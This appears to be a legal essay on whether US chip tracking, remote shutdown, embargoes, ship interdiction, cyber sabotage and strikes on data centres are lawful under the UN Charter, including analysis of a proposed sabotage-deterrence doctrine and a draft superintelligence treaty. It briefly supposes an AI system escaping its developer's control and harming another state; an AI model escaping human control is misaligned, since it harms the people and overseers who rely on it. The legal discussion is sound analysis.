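The United States does not yet require AI chips to report their location, but Congress is close to passing a tracking requirement. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026, and the House of Representatives could vote on it within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. According to a former White House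 official cited in the article, the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

The tracking proposal began as the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill that would have required chips to have a location verification mechanism before export. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips and to mandate any additional mechanisms it found appropriate, which could have included remote shutdown.

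In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a more cautious version for the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would let the department choose among several mechanisms, including data-centre audits, regular declarations by trusted companies, and "pings". In a ping, a chip exchanges signals with a computer at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

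Huizenga's amendment also provided that nothing in it should be read "to direct" the department to require a kill switch or a geofence, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. This wording did not forbid the department to require either one, and the same passage preserved the department's other powers under export control law.

The amendment would have applied only to chips outside the United States, but it would have required the department to explain how the rules would work in countries with laws on privacy or on keeping data at home, and to be flexible where necessary. That could avoid a legal conflict. A ping is unobjectionable on any view of sovereignty if the host government has allowed it, but would probably be a breach on the African Union's view if the government has forbidden it. Government inspectors would need the host state's permission to audit a data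 centre, because they would be exercising official power on its territory.

Experts and companies disagree about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Reliable remote control is further off. Ansari ranks enforcement built into the hardware among the least mature of 20 mechanisms. He cites an estimate that chips that meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of them were in service.

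The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks would make chips less secure, including those that American allies use. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* argues that if the United States alone imposed the controls, other countries could not verify whether it was keeping unmonitored chips for itself or hiding back doors in theirs.

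China raised the same suspicion in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained tracking or remote shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. A year later, when US lawmakers planned to add the chip bills to the defence bill, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, condemned "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told the United States to stop "weaponising" trade and technology. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) does not quote Liu as saying that the bills would violate China's sovereignty.

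China could make that claim if the United States disabled chips on Chinese territory. It has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, when President Xi Jinping said that no state should engage in or support cyber activities that undermine another's national security. Kurosaki points out that China is also widely regarded as one of the most frequent intruders into foreign networks. This reputation makes China a less credible critic but would not legally justify an American shutdown.

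## When preventing access becomes a use of force

A remote command that disables another state's chips may violate that state's sovereignty, but it breaks Article 2(4) of the Charter only if it counts as force. A state may use force against another only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so a measure that counts as force is nearly always unlawful. If the force is grave enough to be an "armed attack", the victim may use force in self-defence under Article 51.

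Some unlawful force falls short of an armed attack. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave ones. According to Batinga's *Reconciling the Global North-South Divide on the Use of Force* (2024), the court put American supplies and training for the contras in the less grave category. A state subjected to less grave force has a legal claim but may not respond with force. The United States, however, claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful force.

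### Why an embargo is not force

Article 2(4) refers to "force" rather than "armed force", which leaves some room for argument about its scope. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, where states drafted the Charter, Brazil proposed an amendment extending the ban to economic measures. The conference rejected it, which is strong evidence that the drafters did not intend "force" to include such measures.

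Developing and communist countries kept trying to have economic pressure treated as aggression or force. In 1952 Bolivia's delegate proposed that the UN treat it as aggression when a state acts alone to deprive another of its income from fair trade or to "endanger its basic economy". In 1964 Ghana, India and Yugoslavia proposed to the committee preparing the 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration that force should include "other forms of pressure", while Britain insisted that it meant armed force. In 1968 ten states, including Algeria, India, Kenya and Nigeria, proposed that force also cover any political or economic pressure that threatened a state's territorial integrity or political independence. Supporters argued that such pressure could be more dangerous to a developing country than armed force.

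The committee never resolved the disagreement. The Declaration's section on the use of force deals only with military force, and economic coercion is placed under non-intervention. Batinga reports that the standard Oxford commentary on the Charter takes this separation as confirmation that Article 2(4) covers only armed force.

The Charter's structure supports the same reading. Article 41 describes the interruption of economic relations as a measure "not involving the use of armed force", and Article 42 provides for military action if such measures are inadequate. The drafters evidently saw an embargo as an alternative to force. Supporters of the wider reading can reply that the drafters wrote "armed force" when they meant it, so "force" alone must mean something broader. That is a fair point about the wording, but it does not explain why the conference rejected Brazil's amendment.

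A minority of lawyers still argue that severe economic harm should count as a use of force. Paust and Blaustein, who criticized the 1973 oil embargo, thought economic coercion could be intense enough to be "comparable to an armed attack". Batinga, an American lawyer, bases a newer version of the argument on how Western governments treat cyber operations, which they increasingly judge by their effects rather than by the weapon used. If a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity can be a use of force, he sees no good reason why an embargo that leaves its people without medicine could never be one.

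He limits the claim to sanctions that are both comprehensive and extraterritorial, such as the American measures against Cuba and Iran. He thinks these resemble a blockade because they also stop third countries from trading with the target. But he concedes that it would be "premature" to say that economic coercion is a use of force under current law.

The main danger in the minority view is that if an embargo were force, a very severe one might be an armed attack, and the target could respond militarily. American officials considered a military response during the oil embargo. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, wrote that he could not rule out military action if a prolonged embargo became a grave act of economic warfare. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told the British ambassador that it was no longer obvious to him that the United States could not use force. Supporters of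 the minority view could avoid this result by holding that an embargo is never an armed attack, however severe, so the target would have a legal complaint but no right to respond with force.

American chip controls would probably not count as a use of force even under Batinga's test. They apply to foreign goods and companies, but they cover one class of products and do not deprive a population of food or medicine. A sudden withdrawal of the cloud services that run a country's hospitals would come closer to meeting the test, although under the prevailing view it would still be a matter of non-intervention or treaty law.

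### Stopping ships and closing ports

Suppose a Panamanian ship carries 10,000 AI chips from Taiwan to state B, and state A wants to stop the delivery. If the ship calls at one of A's ports, customs officers can hold it under A's own law, subject to any treaty that protects goods in transit. On the high seas, Panama normally has sole authority over the ship. If A's navy boards it without Panama's consent, and no exception such as piracy applies, A violates Panama's rights. B's complaint is weaker. It has lost a delivery, but A has not entered its territory or boarded one of its ships.

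The law is unsettled on whether a peaceful boarding is also a use of force. Some scholars think every military operation of this kind falls under Article 2(4), while others exclude minor incidents. But in 2007 an arbitral tribunal found a threat of force, not mere law enforcement, in a case where no shots were fired. In 2000, two patrol boats from Suriname had ordered an oil rig in waters disputed with Guyana to leave within 12 hours or face the consequences. A warship that gave the chip carrier a similar ultimatum could therefore violate Article 2(4) before anyone boarded.

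A single boarding would rarely be an armed attack, but sinking the ship might be one, at least against Panama. In a 2003 case between Iran and the United States, the International Court of Justice left open the possibility that a mine strike on one warship could justify self-defence.

A blockade is a much clearer use of force. It stops the ships of all nations from entering or leaving a state's ports or coasts. Article 3(c) of the 1974 Definition of Aggression, a General Assembly resolution that guides the Security Council, lists a blockade by a state's armed forces as an act of aggression. Before 1945, states used "pacific blockades" to put pressure on others without declaring war. A 1927 League of Nations study suggested they might be among the most effective sanctions available. Under the Charter, a state needs the Security Council's authorisation or a valid claim of self-defence to impose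 a blockade.

A navy that turned back AI chips but let food and oil through would not be running a complete blockade. The nearest precedent is the American "quarantine" of Cuba in 1962, when the navy was prepared to stop ships carrying offensive weapons. The United States avoided the word blockade and relied on a vote of the Organization of American States instead of claiming self-defence. A chip quarantine would still depend on warships and the threat of fire, so it would be very hard to describe as merely an embargo at sea. The effect on B's data centres might be the same as if A had refused export licences, but A would be enforcing its policy by military means against other states' ships.

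### Cyber operations, sabotage and strikes

Under the usual test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a conventional operation that would be a use of force. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* took the phrase from the Nicaragua judgment. Germany expressly adopted the test in 2021, and Batinga lists Australia, Canada, Estonia, Italy, the Netherlands and several others among the states that accept it. The US Defense Department uses a similar comparison for operations that cause physical injury or damage.

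The *Tallinn* experts did not agree on a precise threshold, but they gave examples. Acts that injure or kill people, or physically damage or destroy objects, are uses of force. An operation that seriously injures or kills a number of people, or causes significant damage to property, is an armed attack. Most of the experts did not consider the importance of the target decisive, and they thought the attacker's intention irrelevant. In their view, a state could not avoid the rule by saying it wanted only to delay a rival's research.

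A week-long remote shutdown that leaves 2,000 chips undamaged is probably not a use of force. If state A's operation physically ruins state B's chips, worth $30,000 each, B has lost $60 million of equipment and A has used force. B could also argue that the damage was significant enough to make the operation an armed attack. The hardest case is the deletion of the only copy of a model that cost $1 billion to train. A test based on physical damage would not count this as force, even though the loss is far greater, and states have not settled whether the loss of data counts.

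France has said that a cyber operation without physical effects may be a use of force, and the Netherlands has not ruled out classifying one as force if its financial or economic impact is very serious. These positions bring the law closer to Batinga's argument about sanctions. Michael Schmitt, the American scholar who led the *Tallinn* project, distinguishes cyber operations from sanctions partly by whether the conduct is presumptively lawful, as declining to trade usually is and breaking into another state's systems usually is not.

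Sabotage raises the same questions whether a hacker or an insider carries it out. An insider who secretly makes a training run fail has probably not used force if nobody is hurt and no equipment breaks, but an agent who plants a bomb has. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed a photographer. France apologised and paid New Zealand $7 million after a ruling by the UN Secretary-General. New Zealand sought redress but did not claim a right to use force in response.

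| Measure | When it is force | When it is an armed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to supply or embargo | Not force on the prevailing view | Never on that view |
| Stopping a ship | Violence or a military threat against it; a peaceful boarding is disputed | Rarely; sinking the ship might qualify |
| Blockade | When armed forces close ports or coasts | Usually, if they enforce it on a substantial scale |
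| Cyber operation or sabotage | When it injures people or damages objects; other serious losses are disputed | When it kills or seriously injures a number of people, or does significant damage |
| Missile or air strike | In practically every case | When it destroys a data centre, and probably for much less |

A strike on a data centre is an attack on the state where the building stands, whoever owns the chips. If a state bombed a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, Malaysia would have the clearest right of self-defence. Under the Nicaragua judgment, China could use force in collective self-defence only if Malaysia declared that it had suffered an armed attack and asked for help. China might also claim to be a direct victim, but it would have to show why an attack on a company's property abroad was an attack on China itself.

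### Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. They killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. The raid remains the closest precedent for an attack on a rival's technology programme, because Israel said it wanted to stop Iraq from acquiring a capability.

Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, defended the strike before the UN Security Council on 12 June as an act of self-preservation and an exercise of the inherent right of self-defence preserved by Article 51. Iraq had considered itself at war with Israel since 1948 and denied Israel's right to exist. Blum said that two expected deliveries would give Iraq 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for a bomb, and that years of Israeli diplomacy with Iraq's suppliers had failed.

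Blum also explained the timing of the strike, saying that the reactor would start operating by early September at the latest and that bombing it after that could have spread lethal radioactive fallout over Baghdad. Israel chose a Sunday in the hope that the foreign workers would have left. This was a serious argument about how to limit casualties, but it showed only that Israel's best opportunity to strike was about to pass. Blum estimated that Iraq would have been able to make nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s, but he did not say that Iraq was preparing an attack for any particular date.

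Iraq answered that every country has a sovereign right to pursue science and technology for its development. Unlike Israel, Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it had accepted inspections of all its nuclear activities. The head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Sigvard Eklund, told the Council that inspectors had accounted for all the material in January. He accepted that such a reactor could in theory produce about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, but said this would require additions that an ordinary visual inspection would reveal.

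Much of the legal debate concerned the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American territory in 1837 because Canadian rebels were using it. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers who accept anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that has not yet begun, usually start from this standard. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Uganda's ambassador pointed out that Israel had planned and rehearsed its raid for months, so it had plenty of time to deliberate.

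The states that condemned Israel gave different legal reasons. Spain said that the Charter allows self-defence only after an armed attack and gives no state a right of preventive action as "judge, party and policeman". Britain said that Iraq had not attacked and that there was "no instant or overwhelming necessity", which suggests that such a necessity might have made a difference. China warned that Israel's argument would let Israel bomb any factory or reactor it imagined to be a threat. France asked where the world would end up if a state could appoint itself judge of another's intentions.

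The United States took the narrowest position. At the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), on 19 June, Ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick said that Israel had violated the Charter because it had not exhausted peaceful means. At the same meeting, Iraq's delegate corrected Blum's quotation of Humphrey Waldock, an eminent British jurist. Blum had cited Waldock for the view that a state need not wait for a "perhaps fatal blow", but had left out Waldock's two conditions, that UN action was obstructed or inadequate and that an armed attack was "manifestly imminent".

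The UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned Israel's attack as a "clear violation of the Charter", called on Israel not to repeat it or threaten to, and found Iraq entitled to redress. The resolution also called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. The Council imposed no sanctions, which Iraq blamed on the American veto power. Blum said that Israel would treat the resolution "with the respect it deserves".

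The members also recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to establish "programmes of technological and nuclear development" for peaceful purposes. A government with an AI programme could cite the word "technological". However, like the first paragraph of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, this protects a state's freedom to develop technology but does not entitle it to be supplied by others. The programmes must also be consistent with the goal of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

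Resolution 487 is strong authority against bombing a programme on the ground that it might one day produce a weapon. It does not settle whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent, because Spain, Britain and the United States all voted for it despite disagreeing on that question.

### Later strikes in Syria and Iran

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Most states said little. Their silence is weak evidence that they thought the raid lawful, because Israel did not acknowledge it until 2018 and so for more than ten years made no public legal claim that they could accept or reject.

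The strikes on Iran in June 2025 provoked more argument. Israel attacked nuclear and military sites from 13 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Israel told the Security Council that this was the "last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The United States said it was acting in collective self-defense of Israel and to protect its own interests. Iran's position was weaker than Iraq's had been, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the first strikes, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel in 2024. But American intelligence agencies had concluded earlier in 2025 that Iran was at least a year from a deliverable weapon and had not decided to build one.

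At the Council's emergency meeting on 22 June, only Israel clearly supported the American strikes. Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that they were lawful, while some other states focused on opposing an Iranian bomb. A group of international lawyers called the Israeli and American attacks illegal in a petition on Völkerrechtsblog. The Council did not adopt a resolution like the one of 1981, and the United States could have vetoed one.

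Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) adds that inspectors lost track of about 441 kilograms of highly enriched uranium after the strikes, which makes the claim of necessity harder to defend in retrospect. But lawyers normally judge necessity by what a government could reasonably have known at the time, so this is better evidence about the wisdom of the strikes than about their legality.

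### The proposal to deter AI projects with sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply similar reasoning to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their concern is superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built and controlled it might gain power over everyone else, and a state that lost control of it might endanger everyone.

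"Superintelligence Strategy" expects states to disable a rival's AI project if it could give the rival dominance or escape its control. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. A state would hold back from a bid for dominance because it would expect others to sabotage it. The paper's escalation ladder runs from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The paper describes strikes as "likely unnecessary" and recommends that states develop cyber options to avoid them.

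In legal terms the steps on this ladder differ greatly:

- Spying is not force, although it may breach sovereignty.
- Covert sabotage that only makes a model perform badly is probably not force either, but it may be unlawful intervention, since a state's AI policy normally falls within its reserved domain.
- Cyberattacks that damage equipment are force, and serious damage could make them armed attacks.
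- A strike that destroys a data centre is an armed attack, and the target may respond with force that is necessary and proportionate.

A state that bombs a data centre may intend only a limited act, but unless it has a valid claim of self-defence, it gives its rival a legal right to fight back.

Deterrence also requires threats, and Article 2(4) prohibits threats of force as well as its use. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. Defenders of nuclear deterrence can answer that the retaliation they threaten would be self-defence against an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, want each side's "readiness to maim" to be common knowledge before anyone has attacked. A government that announced it would bomb any data centre that trained a superintelligent model could breach the Charter by making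 the threat, even if it never had occasion to carry it out.

One proposal is that states could use the threat of sabotage as leverage to demand inspections. A government that agreed to inspections because a rival had threatened to bomb its data centres could later deny that the agreement bound it, because Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty obtained through a threat of force that violates the Charter. A threat of sabotage short of force would not trigger this rule, although it could still be coercion.

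### Self-defence against a system that does not exist

Suppose state A believes that state B, which has attacked nobody, will complete a superintelligent model in eight months. On the strict reading of Article 51 that Spain and Mexico gave in 1981, A has no right of self-defence, because the article requires an armed attack.

The *Caroline* test does not help A much. Before attacking, B would have to finish its model, keep control of it, turn it into a weapon and decide to use it. Even if A gave each of these steps a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. International law sets no numerical threshold, but this falls far short of an attack that leaves "no moment for deliberation". In 1981, Uganda objected to force based on "speculative conjecture" about what Iraq might build. A's case would involve more conjecture, because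 the effects of a nuclear bomb were already known, while those of B's unfinished model are less certain.

Hendrycks and colleagues make a strategic argument rather than a legal one, but their reasoning suggests several replies. One is that A would have to act before B completed the model, because if superintelligence gave B a decisive advantage overnight, A would have no second chance. Some governments interpret imminence flexibly enough to give this argument some support. In 2017 the British attorney general endorsed a list of factors for assessing imminence that includes the scale of the likely attack and whether there will be other opportunities to stop it. But the list also includes the probability of an attack, and A would need evidence that B planned one. Israel argued in 1981 and again in 2025 that it was acting at the last opportunity, and few states have accepted that argument.

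They could also point out that Iraq had a clean inspection record, while no agency inspects AI projects, so B could not answer A's suspicions with a report from neutral inspectors. The lack of inspections would make false alarms more likely and real threats harder to rule out. But it does not shift the burden of proof, because a state that claims self-defence must establish the facts on which it relies.

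Another reply is that an AI system could escape B's control and harm A even if B had no hostile intention. Self-defence fits this danger badly because Article 51 concerns armed attacks, and a laboratory accident is not one, however severe the harm. A's fear of an accident might support a demand for safeguards or an appeal to the Security Council, but it would not by itself entitle A to bomb B. Some campaigners also want a treaty on superintelligence.

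Their best reply may be that they are describing how states will behave, but a prediction that states will break a rule does not create an exception to it. They note that Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Frightened governments do contemplate such attacks, but neither of these took place.

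China would find it awkward to claim a right to destroy dangerous AI projects, because it called Israel's justification for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 "gangster logic". The United States voted for Resolution 487, which condemned that attack, but later bombed Iran's nuclear sites in the name of self-defence. The later bombing would make it easier for the United States to justify an attack on a rival's AI project and harder to condemn an attack on its own.

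## Allied restrictions without the Security Council

When several governments jointly restrict a technology, their measures can look much like the sanctions that the Security Council may order under Article 41 of the Charter. Critics can therefore argue that allied controls on chips and chipmaking equipment take over a power that belongs to the Council. On this argument, China would not have to prove coercion or force, because acting without the Council's authorisation would itself be the breach.

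### Whether only the Council may impose sanctions

The case for a Council monopoly on sanctions rests on the Charter's safeguards. Before the Council orders sanctions, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and any of its five permanent members can veto the decision. Allies who act without the Council face neither check. Their sanctions can also weaken the Council's bargaining position. If the Council offered to lift its sanctions in return for inspections, a target that expected the allies to keep theirs would have less reason to agree.

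Article 41 provides only that the Council "may decide" which measures short of force to use and may call on members to apply them. This lets the Council make sanctions compulsory. If it ordered an embargo on AI chips for state B, every other UN member would have to comply, even one that had promised B chips by treaty, because Article 103 ranks Charter obligations above those in other treaties. If three allies agreed on the same embargo themselves, the other 189 members could go on selling to B. The Charter has no general ban on ending trade comparable to its ban on force.

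Article 53 is a bigger obstacle because it is an express prohibition. Under the United Nations' *Chapter VIII*, regional bodies may take "no enforcement action" without the Council's authorisation, except against enemy states of the Second World War. Neither the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together nor the looser Pax Silica partnership is a regional body in any ordinary sense, though the EU fits the description better.

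Even for a regional body, the result depends on whether "enforcement action" includes economic measures. Article 2(7) gives some support for a broad reading, because it uses a similar phrase, "enforcement measures", for what the Council may do under Chapter VII, which includes embargoes. But a broad reading would also mean, oddly, that twenty states that could each lawfully stop trading with a neighbour would break the Charter if they agreed to do so at a regional meeting.

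### The Dominican Republic and Cuba

The question reached the Council in 1960. On 24 June, attackers tried to kill Venezuela's president, Rómulo Betancourt. The Organization of American States (OAS) concluded that the government of the Dominican dictator, Rafael Trujillo, had supported the plot. On 20 August, OAS foreign ministers decided that all members should break off diplomatic relations with the Dominican Republic and partly suspend trade, beginning with arms. They informed the Council but did not ask its permission.

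The Soviet Union supported the sanctions but claimed that they needed the Council's approval. At the UN Security Council's *893rd Meeting* (1960), on 8 September, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, cited Article 53 and proposed a resolution approving the OAS decision, "so as to give it legal force". Argentina's delegate, Mario Amadeo, pointed out that if the Council could approve such measures, it could also annul or revise them. He had "great doubts" about the Soviet interpretation and saw strong reasons for requiring approval only when a regional body used armed force. But he thought Cold War tensions made it a bad time to settle the matter.

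The American magazine Time warned that the Soviet resolution in the Trujillo case would set a precedent for UN intervention in the OAS and in alliances such as NATO. If regional sanctions needed the Council's approval, the Soviet Union could veto them, including any against Cuba, an obvious future target.

Britain proposed a test that avoided this result. Its delegate argued that any state may break off relations with another or restrict trade with it, so "enforcement action" should cover only acts that would be unlawful without a Council decision. On 9 September the Council adopted a rival resolution from Argentina, Ecuador and the United States that only took note of the sanctions. Nine members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Amadeo had acknowledged that this text left the interpretation of Article 53 to be settled later.

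In January 1962, at Punta del Este in Uruguay, the OAS excluded Cuba's government from its work and suspended the arms trade with Cuba. Cuba itself objected and wanted the Council to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. According to the UN Security Council record of the 995th meeting, the questions included whether a regional body could expel a state because of its social system and apply other coercive measures to it without authorisation. At the same meeting, one delegate replied that UN bodies had thoroughly heard Cuba's grievances and had repeatedly decided to take no action. On 23 March seven members voted against asking the Court, and only the Soviet Union and Romania voted in favour.

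These votes are weak authority on the meaning of Article 53. The Council avoided the question in 1960 and refused to refer it to the International Court of Justice in 1962, when most of its members were friendly to the United States. The later actions of regional bodies are better evidence. In 1964 the OAS told its members to stop all trade with Cuba except in food and medical supplies, again without the Council's approval. The Arab League imposed economic sanctions on Syria in 2011. The West African bloc ECOWAS imposed them on Mali in January 2022, and they went ahead even though Russia and China blocked a Council statement of support.

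China could still distinguish the OAS cases from its own. The Dominican Republic and Cuba had both joined a regional system whose treaties provided for sanctions, whereas China has not accepted the authority of any allied body. As Hofer explains, the UN debate on unilateral coercive measures makes the same distinction. It excludes sanctions that an organisation imposes on its own members under its founding treaty, but includes the EU's sanctions on non-members.

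In *Regional Enforcement Action under the United Nations Charter*, McNeill (1975), then a lawyer at the US arms control agency, argued that a regional body always needs the Security Council's authorisation to take enforcement action against a state that does not belong to it. He also wrote that states cannot give themselves powers beyond the Charter by forming a group. But he was mainly concerned with armed force, as in the naval quarantine of Cuba, and did not try to settle what "enforcement action" means.

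If forming a group gives its members no new powers, there seems to be no reason it should take away their freedom to stop trading. The British test therefore works for sanctions on non-members as well as members, and the EU has sanctioned non-members on that understanding for decades. But if a regional embargo, such as one on chips, broke a trade treaty with the target, the states could not lawfully impose it individually, and Article 53 could become relevant again.

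### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which worked in Paris from 1950 to 1994, administered the longest-running allied embargo on technology. Its members were the United States and most of its NATO allies, later joined by Japan and Australia, and they restricted exports to the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom's lists covered arms, nuclear materials and industrial goods with military uses, including semiconductors. CoCom was not a regional organisation and had no founding treaty, and each government applied the lists through its own law. Any member could block another member's request to sell a listed item to a target country as an exception.

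The targeted states sometimes objected to the Western controls on legal grounds, mainly at the start. In 1948 Poland asked the General Assembly to condemn trade discrimination by certain states as contrary to the Charter's purposes, but the Assembly did not adopt its proposal. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that American export licensing broke the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main trade treaty of the time. The other parties rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. Both complaints were made before CoCom began work and concerned discrimination, not the powers of the Security Council.

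After that, communist governments mostly denounced the embargo as a hostile Cold War policy and tried to get round it through smuggling, espionage and their own industries. America's allies made the most detailed legal protest of the period, over the Siberian pipeline in 1982. They objected to the reach of American law into Europe rather than to joint controls themselves.

This record supports the view that allies may co-ordinate their export controls without the Council, but it does not prove that the targets accepted the embargo as lawful. CoCom met in secret, and the Soviet bloc had little prospect of winning a vote against it. Communist states also used their own foreign trade as an instrument of policy, which gave them reason not to argue for a general duty to trade.

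The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Its members agree on control lists but make their own licensing decisions. Under its founding document, the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states.

Wassenaar requires consensus, so a single objection can stop a new control, as Russia has shown since it invaded Ukraine. The same requirement had the opposite effect in CoCom, where a single objection could stop a sale. Even if Russia agreed to add a new type of chipmaking machine to the Wassenaar list, the list would not be directed at China, unlike the main American chip controls.

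The allies have therefore co-ordinated outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, with an exemption for exports to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The arrangement is not a treaty and leaves its members free to be stricter, so this did not break a commitment to Russia. But controls agreed only among allies are easier to portray as bloc policy than a list that Russia has also accepted.

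### Refusing to trade with states outside a treaty

Allies could also write their restrictions into a treaty, but a treaty does not bind states that have not joined it. McNeill cites two judgments from 1929 in which the Permanent Court of International Justice applied this rule, holding that the Treaty of Versailles did not bind Switzerland and that a convention on waterways did not bind Poland. The rule protects outsiders only from obligations, so the parties can still agree to do something that leaves outsiders worse off, such as refusing to sell to them, if each party was already free to do so.

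Article 4 of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricts trade with states outside the treaty. Parties must ban imports of the controlled chemicals from those states and, since 1993, exports to them. The article also covers some products containing the chemicals, and parties must discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. Without these rules, a factory could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold its chemicals back to the parties.

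Article 4 makes an exception that lets the parties trade with a state outside the treaty if they determine that it fully complies with the treaty's main controls and it has submitted data to show this. A state can therefore avoid the restriction by controlling the chemicals, without joining. Every UN member eventually joined, but the trade ban was only one reason. Substitutes were becoming available, and a fund helped developing countries pay for them.

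States that join a new treaty remain bound by their earlier promises to states outside it. Suppose state A promises by treaty to let state B buy 10,000 AI chips a year, then joins a new treaty that forbids sales to outsiders. If B does not join, A must still let B buy the chips. A must renegotiate, lawfully end the first treaty, or break one of the treaties.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

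The most detailed plan for denying AI chips to outsiders is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They acknowledge that governments yet lack the political will to adopt the treaty. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the largest AI training runs and monitored almost all large groups of AI chips.

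States that stayed outside would face several restrictions:

| Subject | What the draft provides for non-parties |
|---|---|
| AI chips and the equipment to make them | Parties presume that they will refuse a sale |
| Other chips made with 28-nanometre or more advanced processes | Parties may sell only with the coalition's authorisation and tracking |
| Renting chips located in a party's territory | Still possible, under the coalition's monitoring; the commentary suggests a ban if necessary |
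| Work towards superintelligence | Parties may take "Protective Actions", normally after steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council |

The refusal to sell AI chips resembles the trade restrictions in Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, and would be lawful on the same basis if the parties had not promised to supply the outsider. The rule on other chips covers those in ordinary phones and laptops, which manufacturers make using 28-nanometre and newer processes. No presumption of refusal applies to these chips, but an outsider's electronics industry would depend on the coalition's permission.

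Article I of the draft goes beyond a refusal to sell. It provides that "only Parties to the Agreement" may own or operate AI chips that could, if unsupervised, lead to superintelligence. The parties can enforce this in their own territory and withhold their own exports, but their treaty cannot make it unlawful for a non-party to run chips it already has or builds itself.

The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. The main limit is 10²⁴ calculations for one training run, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, required. A state that never joined the treaty could therefore face sabotage or military action under the draft for training a similar model for its hospitals. The parties would agree not to treat a properly limited Protective Action as aggression, but that promise would not bind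 the state under attack. The treaty also could not widen the Charter's right of self-defence, because the Charter's ban on force would prevail over the treaty under Article 103.

An outsider might also argue that denying it chips is coercion, since states are normally free to choose whether to join a treaty. Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as a "positive incentive" to join and suggest that the coalition could use economic sanctions where it needs a stronger incentive. Under Helal's test, refusing to sell chips would be lawful pressure if it broke no other obligation. A severity test would give more weight to the outsider's loss, which could be very large if the United States, China and their partners all refused to supply it.

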